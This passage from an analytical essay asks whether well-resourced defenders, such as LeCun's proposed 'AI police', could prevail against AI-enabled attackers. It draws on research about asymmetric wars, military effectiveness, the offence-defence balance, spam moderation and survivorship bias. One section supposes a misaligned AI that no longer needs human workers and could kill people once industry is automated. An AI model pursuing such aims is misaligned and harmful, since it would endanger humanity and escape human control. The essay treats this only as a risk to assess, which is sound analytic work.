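Opposite approaches also became more common, rising from 5.9% of these wars in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998. But this explains only a small part of the trend. Facing the opposite approach cut the strong side's chance of winning by 39 percentage points, from 76% to 37%. A 16-point rise in the share of such wars should therefore have lowered the strong side's overall success rate by about 6 points, but the rate fell by 39. Something else must have changed too, and Arreguín-Toft discusses other candidates, including the spread of modern weapons and the rise of nationalism,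 which may have made people more willing to die resisting an occupier.

Andrew Mack offered an earlier explanation, that the strong side usually has less at stake. The United States could lose in Vietnam and carry on much as before, while North Vietnam was fighting for its survival. This resembles Christiano's point that a majority may spend only a small part of its resources. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often become very determined once they are in a war, and that Mack's theory can't explain why they lose more often than they used to.

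Who was attacking matters a great deal for the claim about AI. The strong side started most of these wars, so its defeats were mostly failed conquests. North Vietnam won without being able to occupy the United States. Lindley and Schildkraut found a similar trend among all states that started wars: they won more than 70% of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. If attacking has become harder, that helps a well-resourced defender who only has to hold on.

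The historical record is worse for LeCun's AI police, which would have to find malicious systems and shut them down. That job looks more like fighting guerrillas, because the weaker side can hide and choose when to strike. Strong states have sometimes beaten guerrillas by attacking the civilians who support them, but a defender who wants to protect those civilians can't do that.

### What a count of soldiers leaves out

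The military scholar Stephen Biddle was much more sceptical about material strength in his 2004 book *Military Power*. He concluded that the standard measures of military capability are "no better than coin flips" at predicting real results (quoted in Beckley, 2010, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*). These measures typically include troop numbers, military spending, population and steel production.

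This is compatible with the 71.5% figure because Arreguín-Toft included only wars with a large gap between the two sides. Material strength can be a poor guide to who wins when the gap is modest and still be a fair one when it is huge.

Biddle thinks the missing factor is how armies use their troops and weapons. Since the First World War, weapons have been so deadly that troops who move together in the open die before their numbers can make a difference. Successful armies spread out, hide, move in small groups while others fire to cover them, and keep reserves well behind the front. He calls this the modern system. It is hard to learn, and an army that hasn't mastered it may gain little from more soldiers or better tanks.

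Iraq had a large, well-equipped army in the 1991 Gulf War but handled it badly. Before the war, American officials, academics and officers used computer models, historical comparisons and professional judgement to forecast their own side's losses. The closest forecast was more than twice the real figure, and most were more than ten times too high.

According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, Biddle tested his theory on three cases that seemed to favour its rivals: a German breakthrough in 1918, a failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in 1944 and the Gulf War of 1991. He then tested it with statistics and computer simulations, and each time it did better than theories based on numbers or technology. Resources still matter in his theory, which a scholarly review, *Military Power* (2005), describes as giving the use of forces as big a role as their size and technology.

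Skill is also hard to judge in advance. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) points out that, by Biddle's own account, forecasts based on tactics, morale and leadership have a poor record too.

Beckley found that in hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, the more economically developed side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. Once he took development into account, culture and education no longer made a significant difference. So resources may matter a lot, because they can make an army better as well as larger. The great powers put much of their economies into fighting the Second World War, and the economist Mark Harrison found that the side that supplied more military resources won.

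The number of chips a company has, like the number of soldiers a country has, is an incomplete measure of strength. Hugging Face, with far less compute than OpenAI, was the first of the two to notice the attack on its systems. Totals also include resources that are needed for other things, such as the compute that AI companies use to serve customers. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley argues for measuring a country's power by what remains after subtracting its liabilities, because population and economic output alone are misleading.

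### Whether technology shifts the balance

AI could still make all these records irrelevant if it changes how hard it is to attack. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks a large change is unlikely, because earlier technologies caused little lasting change in the offence-defence balance.

His main evidence is a graph of the worldwide death rate in war from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, and it was about the same in 1640 as in 1940, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

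Tabarrok finds the same stability in computer security. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, so a lone criminal now carries more computing power than IBM had produced in total by then. Yet viruses and ransomware still threaten only a small part of the online economy. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which he says is roughly what one would expect from economic growth and the move online. Reading a human genome has also become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

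Tabarrok suggests this is because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect their own computers. A new technology that makes attack easier helps each side when it attacks and hurts it when it defends. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to provide strong evidence.

His critics replied that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance. Trenches gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, yet millions died. The death rate may depend mostly on how many losses a country will accept before it gives up, which needn't change when weapons do.

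The number of wars is no better a measure of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) argues that European states fought less often in the century after Napoleon, when attackers had the advantage, than between 1648 and 1789, when defenders did. Fearon's explanation is that rulers who could lose everything in a short war had more reason to avoid one. The paper compares only a few long periods, so other causes are possible. But if the paper is right about who had the advantage, a simple count of wars would wrongly suggest that attackers had it in the earlier period and defenders in the later one.

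The graph's scale also makes the swings look smaller than they are. The death rate mostly moves between about 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. With today's population, that range is 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year. A return to the average a decade later doesn't help the people who died, or a society conquered in the meantime.

In encryption, the balance clearly did shift toward defenders. During the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to break codes such as Germany's Enigma, and nobody could be sure who would win. Today anyone can download free encryption software that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break, though a thief can still get around it by stealing a password. This enormous gain for defenders didn't have to reduce the share of online wealth lost to crime, because people responded by putting far more of their wealth online.

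People can adapt to stronger attacks too. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on security and loses $1 million to fraud. Criminals get better tools, and the bank raises its security spending to $5 million to keep its losses at $1 million. A graph of losses would be flat, although the total cost of crime to the bank has tripled. A fairer test of Tabarrok's view would therefore include what people spend on defence and what they stop doing for fear of attack.

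A new technology can also help whoever learns to use it first. Fearon notes that scholars usually describe tanks as favouring attackers in the 1930s, when few armies outside Germany understood their potential. Yet they describe the balance between NATO and the Soviet bloc as favouring defenders, even though both sides had plenty of tanks. He therefore treats an early lead like Germany's as a change in the balance of power, not in the offence-defence balance. This partly supports Zuckerberg's condition that everyone should have models of a similar generation, but it also means that a few years could be disastrous even if the long-run balance is stable.

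### An opponent that doesn't need people

Tabarrok's explanation depends on attackers having something to defend. A human army that releases a plague may catch it, and its enemies may learn to make one themselves. Neither risk would restrain a misaligned AI that no longer needed human workers, because it would not share the human fragility that Christiano described.

Today's AI needs people to run power stations and repair servers. An AI that killed them would soon stop working unless it had already built machines to replace them. The argument from past wars is therefore more reassuring about the near future than about a world with fully automated industry. It is also more reassuring about conquerors than about people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who may not care whether they survive.

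### Spam and fake accounts

Content moderation, LeCun's model for defence with superior resources, stops most abuse. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, up from 1.2 billion in the previous three months. It estimated that about 5% of its 2.38 billion monthly active accounts, or roughly 119 million, were still fake.

Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If it blocked exactly 99.9%, about 15 million would still get through every day. Gmail has more than 1.5 billion users, so that is at most one message a day for every 100 users.

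These are the companies' own figures, and a rise in the number of fake accounts removed may mean only that spammers created more of them. But the figures do support Zuckerberg's claim in the setting he took it from. The larger side doesn't stop every attack, but it doesn't need to, because most people delete a spam message in a second, a bank can often refund a fraud, and the spammer needs millions of messages to earn much. Platforms can also inspect and delete whatever they host, and learn from every attack they catch.

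Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. If an enemy launched 1,000 warheads and a defence stopped 99% of them, ten would still explode, and each could destroy a city. The nuclear powers have therefore relied mainly on threatening to retaliate and controlling the materials needed to make a bomb. Fearon points out that the major powers have not fought one another since nuclear weapons appeared. This is a success for deterrence between states, but it isn't a precedent for stopping every attack with superior resources.

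### Records that only survivors can keep

The past is a reasonable guide when the opponents are human, each successful attack does limited harm and defenders have time to adapt. Fraud by criminals using AI meets these conditions fairly well. Spam filters improved because companies could fail to block spam millions of times and learn from those failures.

No surviving society has records of its own defence failing completely. Suppose 1,000 isolated civilisations each had a 1% chance every year of a catastrophe that kills everyone. After a century, about 366 would remain, and their historians would find 100 years without such a catastrophe. Historians in a civilisation that had never been in danger would find the same, so neither group could tell from this record alone how safe it had been.

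The problem is less serious for disasters that leave survivors. Conquerors and other peoples recorded the fall of many societies to stronger neighbours. If extinction had been likely for centuries, there would probably have been more disasters that killed about a quarter of humanity, and survivors would have recorded them. The lack of a rising trend in Tabarrok's graph is therefore some evidence that past technologies were not bringing the world close to extinction. It is much weaker evidence about a weapon whose first use could kill everyone, because such a weapon might cause no smaller disasters beforehand.
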